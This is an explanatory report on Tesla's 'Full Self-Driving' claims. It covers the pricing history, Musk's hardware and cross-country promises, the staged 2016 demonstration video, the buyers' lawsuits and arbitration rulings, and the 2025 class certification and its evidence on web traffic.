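# Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" claims: the buyers' lawsuits, the regulators and the renaming of the feature

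## What Tesla sold, what it promised and who could object

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a package of driver-assistance software that the American car maker Tesla has sold since October 2016. The software can steer, brake and accelerate on nearly all roads, but a person has to sit behind the wheel, watch the traffic and step in when it makes a mistake. Tesla told early customers that their cars already had the equipment to drive with nobody in charge, and that the software to do so would follow. Ten years later, customers are still waiting for that software, and some have sued. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, federal safety officials sought recalls, and Germany objected to the name. Over the same years, Tesla changed the name and rewrote the small print. To judge whether the complaints caused these changes, one has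 to know exactly what Tesla sold and how it described it.

On 21 October 2026 Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions. That count includes people who had paid once, up front, as the electric-vehicle reporter Lambert noted in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (2026). On the same day Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told shareholders that the new date for unsupervised FSD in customers' cars was the second quarter of 2027. Even then, Lambert reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026), owners would be adding their cars to Tesla's small ride-hailing fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only in the parts of six metropolitan areas where that fleet already operates.

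### The SAE levels

Engineers rate how much of the driving a car does on a scale from 0 to 5, first issued in 2014 by SAE International, a society of automotive engineers. At Level 0, the driver does the driving, though the car may warn of a vehicle in the blind spot or brake briefly in an emergency. At Level 1, the car either keeps its distance from the car ahead or stays in its lane. At Level 2, it does both at once, but the driver must watch the road throughout and brake if the car fails to slow for a red light. At Level 3, the driver can look away while the car handles a situation such as a traffic jam, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within the area and conditions it is designed for. A Level 5 car has no such limits.

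PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart for the general public, puts the dividing line between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with their feet off the pedals and their hands off the wheel. From Level 3, that person is not driving while the feature is on.

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to whichever feature is switched on at the time, based on the role the design gives the human. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The levels don't measure skill, though people often think they do. Software could complete a thousand trips without an error and remain at Level 2 as long as its maker requires somebody to watch.

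FSD is a Level 2 system, and Tesla does not dispute this. In 2023 Tesla filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects. Tesla wrote in it that the driver is responsible for the car whenever the feature is on and "must constantly supervise the feature". Tesla still classed the software as Level 2 in October 2025, when NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. SAE calls Level 2 "Partial Driving Automation" and Level 5 "Full Driving Automation", which is uncomfortably close to the name Tesla chose for a Level 2 product.

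### Three packages and a moving price

Tesla has sold its driver assistance in three tiers. The basic tier, Autopilot, combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages its speed. Both are Level 2 features, according to Tesla's recall notice *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*. Enhanced Autopilot (EAP) added automatic parking, two versions of a "Summon" function that moves the car without anyone in it, and Navigate on Autopilot, which guides the car along a highway from on-ramp to off-ramp. FSD included all of that and also responded to stop signs and traffic lights and steered automatically on city streets. This breakdown comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), a ruling in the main buyers' lawsuit. Buyers could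 order EAP by itself until early 2019 and again between the second quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2024. At other times they had to buy FSD to get EAP's features.

The price of FSD changed often enough that two owners of the same model could have paid very different sums for the same software. Most of the figures below come from Armstrong's *Tesla FSD Cost and Price Increase History*.

| Period | US price of FSD | Terms |
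|---|---|---|
| From October 2016 | $3,000 | On top of $5,000 for EAP; $4,000, and later $5,000, for buyers who added FSD after delivery |
| April to May 2019 | $5,000 | EAP features included from here on |
| May to August 2019 | $6,000 | |
| August 2019 to July 2020 | $7,000 | |
| July to October 2020 | $8,000 | |
| October 2020 to January 2022 | $10,000 | Monthly subscription available from 2021, at first for $199 |
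| January to September 2022 | $12,000 | |
| September 2022 to September 2023 | $15,000 | |
| September 2023 to April 2024 | $12,000 | |
| April 2024 to February 2026 | $8,000 | Subscription cut to $99 a month |
| After 14 February 2026 | No one-time price | Subscription only |

(In the public version of the court's order the price range is blacked out, a redaction that the law blogger Tushnet, in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, called bizarre, since Tesla had advertised the prices to everyone.)

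Between April 2019 and September 2022 every change in the price was a rise, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, used the rises to sell the package. He gave American owners until 17 January 2022 to buy before the price went up by a fifth, as Hetzner reported in *Tesla fans start to doubt Elon Musk after latest price hike* (2022). That August he set a new deadline of 5 September, ahead of a $3,000 rise that Fortune (2022) called the largest to date. Customers who believed that the software would one day drive alone had a reason to buy early, because waiting would cost more. But the price later fell, and someone who paid $15,000 in September 2022 could see the same package on sale for $8,000 nineteen months later.

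Thomas LoSavio, who later became the lead plaintiff in the buyers' case, paid $5,000 for EAP and $3,000 for FSD on a new Model S in early 2017. EAP covered parking, summoning and highway features, some of which were late. FSD was for city driving, which did not yet exist. Tesla gave a test version of the street-driving software, FSD Beta, to a limited group in October 2020, and opened it to every North American buyer of the package only in November 2022. Buyers who paid when LoSavio did therefore waited more than five years for general access, and the software still needed supervision. Even ordinary functions came late on the first of the new cars. The Drive reported at the launch that automatic emergency braking, lane holding and active cruise control would be limited at first, and that Tesla would enable them later by remote update.

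Buyers who paid ahead already had the car, with its cameras and computer installed, and were waiting for software that Tesla would send wirelessly at a date it did not guarantee. Late software would mean a longer wait, but if the cameras or computer were inadequate, no software update could fix them. Tesla's claim about the hardware was therefore the one that mattered most to anyone deciding whether to pay.

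Unlike one-time buyers, subscribers pay for what the software does this month and can stop. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026) gave the final choice as $8,000 once or $99 a month. At those prices, a one-time buyer would have needed nearly seven years to come out ahead. Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* reports that three quarters of Tesla's North American deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 included FSD, up from 55 per cent a quarter earlier. Tesla credits the software. But in January 2026 it had also stopped fitting Autosteer to new cars as standard, which left customers who wanted the car to keep its own lane with little else to order. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks.

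### What Tesla promised

Two claims run through the litigation, and the court gave each a label.

The Hardware Statement is the claim that Tesla's cars already had the hardware they needed for full self-driving. Musk said at a press conference on 19 October 2016 that "all cars exiting the factory have hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy". Tesla published a blog post the same day titled "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware". Its website said the cars had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety "substantially greater than that of a human driver". The claim stayed on the site's Autopilot page from October 2016 until August 2024 and appeared at various times on the Model S and Model X pages. Tesla repeated it in a newsletter in November 2016 and on an earnings call in May 2017.

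At least some readers took the blog post as a promise about the near future. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprinted it with the comment "The cars will drive themselves." One enthusiastic website can't show what customers in general believed, but its writer had no grievance or lawsuit against Tesla.

The Cross-Country Statement is a forecast with several versions. In January 2016 Musk wrote on Twitter that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York. At the October press conference the plan was a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to Times Square by the end of 2017, "without the need for a single touch", including charging. In May 2017 Musk wrote that the drive was "still on for end of year" and "just software limited". In May 2019 he wrote that Tesla could have "gamed" such a trip in 2018, and that when it made the drive in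 2019, everyone with FSD would be able to do the same. As of August 2025, Tesla did not dispute that it had not yet delivered the capability. Unlike the Hardware Statement, this claim appeared in Musk's remarks and tweets, and the district court found no evidence that Tesla ever put it on the website.

The two kinds of claim differ in more than the channels Tesla used to make them. A statement about what equipment a car contains, and what that equipment can do, describes the car as sold that day. A forecast can turn out wrong without anyone having lied, so a person who complains about one usually has to show that the speaker did not believe it or had no proper basis for it.

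In October 2016 Tesla also released a film that looked like proof of its claims. In nearly four minutes, a Model X leaves a driveway, stops at intersections and red lights, takes a highway, drops its passenger at an office and parks, while the driver's hands hover just below the wheel. CBS News' *Tesla engineer says company faked "full autopilot" video* reports that the film opened with text telling viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Musk promoted the film with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

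Elluswamy, then the director of Autopilot software, later explained under oath how the team had made the film. He was testifying in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*. The car followed a route that the team had chosen and mapped in 3D beforehand, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs, and the car hit a fence during an attempt to show it parking with nobody inside. Elluswamy said that the film did not show what a production car could do at the time, and that its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". That explanation makes sense for a prototype demonstration, but viewers had no way of knowing that they were watching one. The film was still on Tesla's website in August 2025.

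Tesla did qualify its claims. Throughout the period, its Autopilot page carried some version of a caveat that self-driving functionality was "dependent upon extensive software validation and regulatory approval", which might vary widely from place to place. Manuals and contracts described the technology as driver assistance, and Tesla stated on its website that the features did not make the car autonomous. A careful reader would have understood that the car could not yet drive itself.

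Neither the manuals nor the caveat addressed the hardware. The manuals described what the car could already do, and the caveat listed software testing and regulatory approval as the remaining steps. As the district court observed, a customer could accept the caveat and still believe that the car had all the equipment it would ever need. The mention of regulators could even reassure customers by suggesting that officials were delaying a finished product. LoSavio's lawyers produced evidence that Tesla had never applied for the approval California required to deploy a car at Level 3 or above, a category that includes fully self-driving cars. On that evidence, regulators in California, then Tesla's home market, had no application to delay.

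### The hardware itself

Tesla kept changing the equipment while the sentence on its website stayed much the same. Hardware 1, from 2014, used a chip from the Israeli firm Mobileye and predates the promise. Hardware 2, announced in October 2016, had eight cameras, a forward radar, ultrasonic sensors and an Nvidia computer. Hardware 2.5 followed in August 2017 with more processing power and some extra wiring for redundancy. Tesla designed its own chip for Hardware 3. Hardware 4, which reached customers from January 2023, has a still more powerful computer and cameras with a wider field of view, partly to deal with blind spots.

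Tesla began fitting Hardware 3 to new cars in the spring of 2019, although the district court, relying on an expert's report, places its release in 2021. Using the later date would put two years' worth of cars in the wrong generation. In 2021 Tesla changed the sensors instead, when it began leaving the radar out of new cars and relying on cameras.

Tesla said that FSD required Hardware 3, so cars it had sold from 2016 to early 2019 as having everything needed for full self-driving needed a new computer. Tesla fitted it without charge for people who had bought the package outright. The free replacement kept the promise in one sense, but it showed that the original statement about those cars had been wrong. In January 2025, Musk conceded that FSD buyers with Hardware 3 would need an upgrade too.

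### Selling without dealers

Tesla sells cars through its own website and showrooms, while most car makers in the United States sell through independent dealers. It reaches customers through its website, social media accounts, events and Musk's personal Twitter account rather than through television advertising, which most car makers use.

Tesla's marketing claims are easier to challenge because it sells its cars directly. Buyers of another make might have heard different sales pitches from different dealers, and a court would have to find out what each buyer was told. Tesla's customers had the Autopilot page, which the district court called the "principal source of detailed marketing information from Tesla", and which was usually the only written source. Tesla also has no intermediary to blame for the wording. Because it is a retailer, it needs a dealer's licence in California as well as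 a manufacturer's, which gives the state's licensing agency a power over its sales that it would not have over a company that only built cars.

### Who could object

Losing a few thousand dollars matters to a buyer, but the sum is too small to cover the cost of suing a large company, so buyers have strong reasons to sue as a group. Public authorities can act without a buyer bringing a case, but each only within its own statute. The federal safety agency's law, for example, is about danger. In *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners about the 2023 recall, Tesla declares a defect "which relates to motor vehicle safety" and offers new software. The test would have been the same had the product carried a modest name, because how honestly a product is named does not determine how well it drives.

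Under European type approval, a maker has to satisfy an authority before it sells a feature, so the company carries the burden that falls on the complainant or the government in the United States. That gives officials influence when the company most wants something from them. Tesla now sells the software in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany called the old name misleading, but the American product is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as Lambert reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

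| Who can act | What they must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers, under California law | A false or misleading claim that would matter to a reasonable consumer; for fraud or negligent misrepresentation, also that Tesla knew it was false or had no reasonable grounds for it | Refunds or damages; a court order against repeating the claim |
| California DMV | Untrue or misleading advertising by a company that holds a state licence | Suspension or loss of the licence to make or sell cars in the state |
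| State attorneys general | Deception of consumers in their state | Civil penalties, repayment to customers and court orders, or a settlement on similar terms |
| NHTSA | A safety defect in the car or its software | A recall with a free remedy; fines for a maker that does not comply |
| Foreign approval bodies | In Europe the maker must show that the feature meets the rules | Refusal, conditions on approval, or its withdrawal |

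## The buyers' lawsuits and which claims survived, 2017 to 2024

The first buyers to sue Tesla as a group complained about Enhanced Autopilot, the cheaper package. On 19 April 2017, six months after it went on sale, Dean Sheikh and other owners filed a class action in the federal court in San Jose, suing on behalf of everyone in the same position. They alleged that Enhanced Autopilot features had not arrived on the schedule Tesla had given, and that new Teslas lacked safety features that were standard on older ones. They called the system "essentially unusable and demonstrably dangerous", according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Settles Class Action Over ‘Inoperable’ Autopilot Features* (2018).

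The two sides settled after a one-day mediation. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2018), filed that May, Tesla agreed to pay $5,415,280 into a fund for US residents who had bought EAP with a Model S or Model X delivered by 30 September 2017. The lawyers could take up to $976,000 and the five named plaintiffs up to $4,800 each, which left about $4.4 million for buyers. An administrator would calculate each buyer's share from what Tesla was telling customers about EAP at the time of purchase, what it had released since, and how many months the buyer had had the car. Buyers did not have to file a claim. Payments ranged from $20 to $280 for a package that had cost $5,000. If nobody received more than $280, at least 15,700 people must have shared the money. Daily Journal's *Judge approves $5.4M settlement in class action against Tesla* (2018) reported in November that Judge Beth Labson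 Freeman had approved the settlement. She thought the sum substantial for a consumer class of that size.

Tesla denied any fault, and the parties agreed that nobody could use the settlement as evidence of liability in a later case. Tesla reaffirmed its commitment to release the missing EAP features but gave no date. Courthouse News reported that Tesla publicly acknowledged deficiencies in the first rollout. Fox Business' *Tesla settles class-action lawsuit over 'dangerous' Autopilot system* carried a statement in which the company said that it wanted to do right by its customers and would make the same offer to buyers worldwide. Tesla also maintained that it had never claimed its cars could already drive themselves.

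The settlement compensated buyers for the delay, so those who had waited longer received more. In exchange, class members gave up their claims about EAP and the safety features. The agreement did not resolve whether the cars had the hardware to drive themselves, as Tesla had promised buyers of the more expensive package.

### The suits of September 2022

Five owners filed separate suits in September 2022. One of them, Briggs Matsko, had paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot on a 2018 Model X. According to *Tesla Buyers Say Elon Musk Overhyped Self Driving Tech*, an article on the website of his lawyers, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, the complaint alleged that Musk had been promising full self-driving "in a year" since 2016 and that Tesla was not "remotely close" to it. Matsko also alleged that Tesla had privately admitted this to regulators and used its customers as untrained testers. The court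 combined the suits as *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*. The five plaintiffs in the joint complaint, filed that October, were Thomas LoSavio, Brenda Broussard, Dominick Battiato, Christopher Mallow and Jazmin Imaguchi.

LoSavio, a retired California lawyer, had bought his Model S with both packages in January 2017. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* summarises later filings on what he had relied on. He saw the Hardware Statement on Tesla's website in October 2016 and again in a newsletter that November. He had also read that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country, and assumed from this that he would have the software in a year or two. He said he discovered the alleged fraud in April 2022, more than five years after he paid.

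The plaintiffs brought several kinds of claim, and these differ in what a buyer has to prove.

A warranty claim treats the seller's statement as part of the bargain, so the buyer must show that the goods fell short of what the seller promised, but not that anybody lied. An express warranty comes from the seller's own words. The law adds an implied warranty to most sales, usually that the goods are fit for ordinary use. The plaintiffs pleaded both, along with claims under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a federal statute that lets consumers sue over broken warranties.

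Fraud is harder to prove. The seller must have made a false statement knowing it was false, and the buyer must have relied on it and lost money as a result. Negligent misrepresentation doesn't require that knowledge, only that the seller had no reasonable grounds for believing the statement. If Musk believed in 2016 that the cars had all the equipment they needed, but had no good basis for the belief, the fraud claim would fail but the negligent misrepresentation claim could still succeed. The plaintiffs also sued for ordinary negligence, and for unjust enrichment on the ground that Tesla had kept money for something it never delivered.

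California's three consumer statutes overlap a good deal. The False Advertising Law forbids advertising that the seller knows or should know is untrue or misleading. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act lists forbidden practices, including presenting goods as having characteristics, uses or benefits they lack. The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so a seller who violates either of the other two usually violates it too. Buyers can recover damages under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, but under the other two they can get only their money back and a court order. Courts apply the reasonable consumer test to all three, asking whether an ordinary buyer would probably be misled on an important point. How customers would have understood Tesla's website therefore matters more than what Musk privately believed.

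### Four plaintiffs go to arbitration

Tesla first responded in November 2022. Its *Motion to Compel and Stay Pending Arbitration and Motion to Dismiss* (2022) asked the court to send four of the plaintiffs to private arbitration and to dismiss the claims of the fifth, LoSavio, as filed too late. Neither request depended on whether Tesla's advertising was true. District Judge Haywood Gilliam granted both on 30 September 2023 in *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al* (2023).

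The four had ordered their cars online, and Tesla's order agreement contained an arbitration clause. A single arbitrator decides any dispute about any aspect of the customer's relationship with Tesla. The clause also covers claims that arose before the sale, "such as claims related to statements about our products", wording that fits false advertising claims. Customers can bring claims only for themselves, not as members of a class. Tesla pays the arbitration fees, hearings take place in the customer's own city or county, and customers can choose small claims court instead. Buyers can opt out of arbitration by sending Tesla a letter within 30 days of signing.

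The plaintiffs argued that they had never properly agreed to this. Buyers could order without opening the order agreement. The payment page said "By placing this order, I agree to" and gave a link to the agreement, just above the "Place Order" button. The plaintiffs called the text small and easy to miss, and said that Tesla's sample screenshots could not prove what each of them had seen. They cited a Kansas case in which Tesla had lost on this point, but the Kansas buyers said they had ordered by telephone, and Tesla had produced only an unsigned form with no connection to them. In California, Tesla had kept the version of the page in use on each date of purchase. Gilliam found that the sentence was as large as the text on the button, that the link was blue, and that the page had little else to distract a buyer. He contrasted it with a website in an earlier appeal, which had put its terms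 in tiny grey type between a large box and a bright green button.

He also rejected the argument that the clause was unconscionable, which in California means both that the weaker party had no fair chance to refuse it and that its terms are unfairly one-sided. The agreement was only a few pages long, the clause was in its own text box, and buyers could opt out. The plaintiffs complained that Tesla had not supplied the arbitrators' rules, but the clause told customers where to find them.

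The plaintiffs' last argument relied on *McGill v. Citibank*, in which the California Supreme Court refused to enforce an arbitration clause that took away a consumer's right to seek an order protecting the public. Gilliam read the case more narrowly than the plaintiffs did. He held that a company may not bar such requests in every forum but may require customers to make them to an arbitrator, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that Tesla's clause did more than that. Tesla also wanted the arbitrator to decide whether the clause was enforceable. Gilliam sided with the plaintiffs on that preliminary point because the clause's wording allowed a court to decide, but he rejected all their objections to the clause.

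Gilliam paused the case for the four while they pursued arbitration individually. His ruling did not address what Tesla had told them about its cars. The same arbitration clause bound nearly everyone who had bought from Tesla since the company introduced it. Data that Tesla later gave the court showed that at least 212 FSD customers had opted out of arbitration between June 2017 and July 2024.

Tesla's records showed LoSavio as the only one of the five plaintiffs to have opted out. His original order may not have contained the clause at all, because the court later treated 19 May 2017 as the end of the period before arbitration, and he had bought his car that January. (The date is exactly a month after Sheikh sued, which may be coincidence.)

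### LoSavio's deadline

LoSavio could stay in court, but he had sued more than five and a half years after buying the car. The time limits on his claims ranged from two to four years, so even the longest had expired in January 2021 unless some rule extended it.

LoSavio's main argument was the continuing violation doctrine, which treats a series of wrongs as one and starts the limitations period at the last of them. He said Tesla had kept announcing that self-driving was just around the corner. Gilliam doubted that the doctrine applied to advertising, and the few courts that had considered the question had required repeated purchases. One court allowed a claim by a woman who had bought coconut oil about once a month for five years, relying on the label each time. Another refused to apply the doctrine for a man who had bought a single gun. LoSavio had bought one car, and Gilliam thought his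 injury was complete and apparent in January 2017 and that he could presumably discover the system's limitations whenever he drove.

That reasoning fits a delivered feature that works badly better than it fits FSD, because the street-driving software did not exist in 2017. LoSavio already knew the software had not arrived, but he could not have learned from driving the car that it wasn't coming, or that the car lacked the equipment to run it.

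LoSavio also argued that Tesla had concealed the fraud and lulled him into waiting, but he did not allege that he had seen any of Tesla's later statements or put off suing because of them. Gilliam dismissed his claims and, "out of an abundance of caution", gave him 21 days to amend his complaint.

The same order disposed of the buyers' request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have applied while the case continued. The buyers wanted Tesla to stop marketing "Full Self Driving Capability", stop selling the beta software, deactivate it in customers' cars and tell every customer that words such as "self-driving" and "autonomous" were inaccurate. Tesla replied in April 2023 that it had always been upfront about the limits of its systems, according to Law360's *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al*. Gilliam did not have to decide who was right, because four plaintiffs were in arbitration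 and the fifth had sued too late, so nobody before him had a live claim to support an injunction.

### The order of 15 May 2024

LoSavio filed a second amended complaint, and the case passed to another judge, Rita Lin. Tesla moved to dismiss again in January 2024, arguing that his claims were on their "last legs" (Chiem, 2024, *Tesla Eyes Exit From Revised 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Suit*). On 15 May Lin rejected much of the motion. At this stage a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Lin did not find that Tesla had deceived anyone (Claims Journal, 2024).

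This time the delay did not defeat LoSavio's case. *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Makes Headway in Court* quotes a passage from Lin's order that probably explains why. "Tesla did not recite the same lie time and time again," she wrote. Its alleged lies had advanced "incrementally and with increasing specificity". Examples included Musk's alleged remark in April 2017 that people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, and the forecast of more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. LoSavio already owned the car by then, so these statements can't have persuaded him to buy it, but they can help explain why a buyer promised self-driving "next year" would wait another year before concluding that he had been cheated. Gilliam had found no such explanation in the earlier complaint.

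Lin then reviewed Tesla's statements and let the fraud, negligence and statutory claims proceed only to the extent that they relied on the Hardware Statement or the Cross-Country Statement.

The Hardware Statement was the more straightforward of the two. It described equipment already in the car, and LoSavio could identify the page and the newsletter where he had read it. He also gave specific reasons for thinking it untrue. Lin held that the complaint "plainly alleges sufficient falsity" in the claim that the hardware could support high or full automation, according to *Stay ADvised* (2024), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's newsletter on advertising disputes. Tesla still had the statement on its Autopilot page when she ruled, and removed it three months later.

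The Cross-Country Statement was only a forecast, but it specified a route and a deadline, and LoSavio alleged that he had relied on it before buying. The claims about future developments with no stated date failed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the ruling, LoSavio had not alleged that Tesla promised full autonomy by a particular date or knew its timetable was unrealistic.

Sellers therefore benefit from being vague. Tesla's caveat about validation and regulatory approval gave no date, so a buyer could wait indefinitely without Tesla missing a deadline. But Musk often named dates in public, and one of LoSavio's two surviving claims was based on those statements.

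A related rule protects puffery, meaning boasts so general that no sensible buyer would treat them as fact. A car maker can call its product the future of driving without having to prove it. Both surviving statements are much more definite. An engineer can test whether a computer and a set of cameras are sufficient for a given level of automation, and anyone can check whether a car crossed the country in 2017. Exact wording also mattered in a separate suit by Tesla's investors, which failed on appeal in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reported that the judges read Musk as saying only that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it.

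The 2016 film of a Model X driving itself was not one of the two statements, so LoSavio could not base a fraud claim on the film alone. The film was misleading about what the car could do, but it contained no promise about when customers would have the software, and Tesla had stated on its website whatever the film implied about the hardware. The film remained part of the factual background, and the court described it again in 2025. The allegations about crashes and about customers serving as test drivers also no longer supported separate claims.

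Lin dismissed all the warranty claims, express and implied. Those claims would have let the buyers argue that they had paid for self-driving and never received it, whether or not Tesla had been honest. LoSavio now had to show that what Tesla told him was false or misleading when he bought the car, which for the hardware meant early 2017.

The ruling also left the product's name largely out of the case. The plaintiffs had argued from the start that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were themselves misleading. After May 2024 their claims depended on two statements Tesla had made about the product, and Tesla could in principle stop making both without changing the name.

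A court order on future marketing was still possible, but Tesla had challenged LoSavio's standing to seek one. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must show that he risks being harmed again, and someone who already knows a claim is false is not obviously at risk from it. Lin gave LoSavio another chance to answer this objection, and he filed a third amended complaint on 5 June 2024. Her ruling also let each side demand documents and sworn testimony from the other before trial. By then LoSavio was the only plaintiff left in court, and Lin had not yet decided whether he could sue on behalf of anyone else.

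## Whether buyers can sue as a group: certification and its reversal

On 6 May 2025 Thomas LoSavio, the only plaintiff still in court, asked Judge Rita Lin for permission to sue on behalf of other FSD buyers. He had paid $3,000 for the package, far less than a fraud trial costs. Lin granted most of his request on 18 August 2025, but three appeal judges reversed her decision on 16 October 2026. The courts disagreed about whether all the buyers had seen the Hardware Statement, Tesla's claim that its cars had the equipment for full self-driving. Neither court decided whether that claim was false.

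### The test for a class action

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. The plaintiff has to prove that each of the rule's requirements is more likely than not met, and the Supreme Court expects judges to do a "rigorous analysis" of the evidence before they certify a class.

| Requirement | What the plaintiff must show | Tesla's response to LoSavio |
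|---|---|---|
| Numerosity | Too many people for each to join the suit by name; 40 is usually enough | Not contested |
| Commonality | A shared question whose answer would help decide everyone's claim | Contested |
| Typicality | The named plaintiff's claim resembles the other members' claims | Contested, because he sued late |
| Adequacy | He and his lawyers have no conflict with the members and will pursue the case properly | Contested on the same ground |
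| Predominance | The shared questions outweigh the individual ones | Contested |
| Superiority | One case is a better way to settle the dispute than many | Not contested |

Every class needs numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy. A class that wants money also needs predominance and superiority. A class that wants only a court order needs neither of those two, but its members must all have the same complaint about the defendant's conduct, so that a single order would help them all.

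Predominance is usually the hardest requirement in a false advertising case. The judge asks what evidence would prove each element of each claim. Whether Tesla's cameras and computers were good enough for full self-driving is a common question, because an engineer's testimony could answer it for everyone who owned the same equipment. What a particular buyer read before ordering is an individual question. If the court had to ask it of thousands of people, there would be little point in trying their claims together.

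When a seller has made the same important misstatement to a whole class, California law lets a court infer that the members relied on it, so they don't each have to prove reliance. The state's consumer statutes allow a similar shortcut. The inference applies only if the statement reached the members, so LoSavio had to prove what lawyers call classwide exposure.

### The classes Lin certified

LoSavio had proposed classes that covered January 2016 to the present and included buyers of Enhanced Autopilot (EAP), the cheaper package. Lin's order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California narrowed them to people who bought or leased a Tesla and paid separately for FSD, either once or by subscription. Members must also have acquired the car in California or live there now.

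The California Pre-Arbitration Class covered people who paid between 20 October 2016 and 19 May 2017, before Tesla's arbitration agreement applied. The California Arbitration Opt-Out Class covered those who paid between 19 May 2017 and 31 July 2024 and opted out of the agreement. The injunction class covered members of either class who had said that they would like to buy or subscribe to FSD in future but could not rely on Tesla's advertising.

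The outer dates of the class periods came from Tesla's website. An archived copy showed that the Autopilot page dated from 20 October 2016, and Tesla removed the Hardware Statement from the page in August 2024. Lin would not extend the classes beyond those dates because she thought the other places where the statement appeared were not enough to establish exposure without the website.

The court blacked out the size of both damages classes in the public version of the order. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) put the total in the thousands.

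### Exposure to the two statements

Courts readily find that all the buyers in a class were exposed to a disputed claim when it is on the product's label, since every buyer handles the package. They can also find this after very extensive advertising, such as the decades of cigarette advertising that the California Supreme Court considered in the *Tobacco II Cases* (2009). But in *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to infer exposure from brochures and a few months of television commercials for a braking system, because too many buyers had not seen them.

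Tesla had no label or television campaign. Lin accepted that the channels it used, mainly web pages, a newsletter and Musk's public remarks, might not be enough in a case against a traditional car maker, but she thought Tesla's way of selling justified a different approach. Buyers had no independent dealer to consult, and the Autopilot page was typically the only written description of the features that Tesla gave them. They could order without opening the page, but Lin found it reasonable to infer that almost all of them would have read it before spending thousands of dollars. She compared the page to packaging. Courts infer that shoppers were exposed to the claims on a box because they very likely saw it, even though some never read it.

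She also reasoned that news articles, word of mouth and YouTube videos of cars driving themselves would have reinforced Tesla's message, even when they did not repeat the Hardware Statement. Gerald Goldhaber, LoSavio's communications expert, testified that Tesla had spread the statement consistently through all its channels.

Goldhaber said much the same about the Cross-Country Statement, Musk's forecast that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country, but this time Lin was not persuaded. Musk had made the forecast once at a press conference and three times on Twitter. The 2019 tweet drew about 2,300 engagements (replies, likes and similar responses) and the 2017 tweet about 300. LoSavio had no figure for the 2016 tweet. Musk had more than 200 million followers, but that did not show how many people had read any of the tweets, and Goldhaber had not counted views or press coverage.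 Lin also found no evidence that the forecast had ever been on Tesla's website. LoSavio pointed to the promotional film there, but it showed one car on one drive and did not mention crossing the country.

The forecast therefore dropped out of the class claims, although LoSavio had read about it before he bought his car. Lin would not infer that buyers had seen the tweets without proof of how many people had read them. She had no proof of how many buyers had read the Autopilot page either, but she inferred that they had, because people about to buy FSD would look there for information. She certified the Hardware Statement on the basis of that inference.

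### The web traffic

Tesla tried to disprove the assumption with its own visitor counts. A witness named Lee had taken monthly figures from Google Analytics, which records visits to websites, for January 2017 to March 2025. In December 2019 more than 11 million people visited Tesla's site, about 14,000 of them visited the Autopilot page, and about 1,000 visited the blog post of October 2016. Tesla called this a "sliver" of its traffic:

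14,000 ÷ 11,000,000 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

By those figures, roughly one visitor in 800 opened the page. If FSD buyers had opened it at the same rate as other visitors, hardly any of them would have seen the Hardware Statement there.

Lin answered that FSD buyers differ from other visitors to the site, many of whom have no intention of buying the package. The relevant figure was the share of FSD buyers who had opened the page, which Tesla's table did not include.

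Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people bought FSD in December 2019. The page's 14,000 visitors could have included all of them or none, so the share of buyers who saw the page can't be worked out from the traffic count. The count would limit that share only if buyers outnumbered visitors. With 20,000 buyers, for instance, no more than 70 per cent could have seen the page that month, although some of the rest might have read it earlier.

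The table also left out people who browsed in private mode or used ad blockers, and it did not cover the Model S and Model X pages, which had carried the Hardware Statement at times. It began in January 2017 but had no data for the Autopilot page from January to November of that year, so all of Tesla's evidence about how few people opened that page came from after the buyers in the Pre-Arbitration Class had paid.

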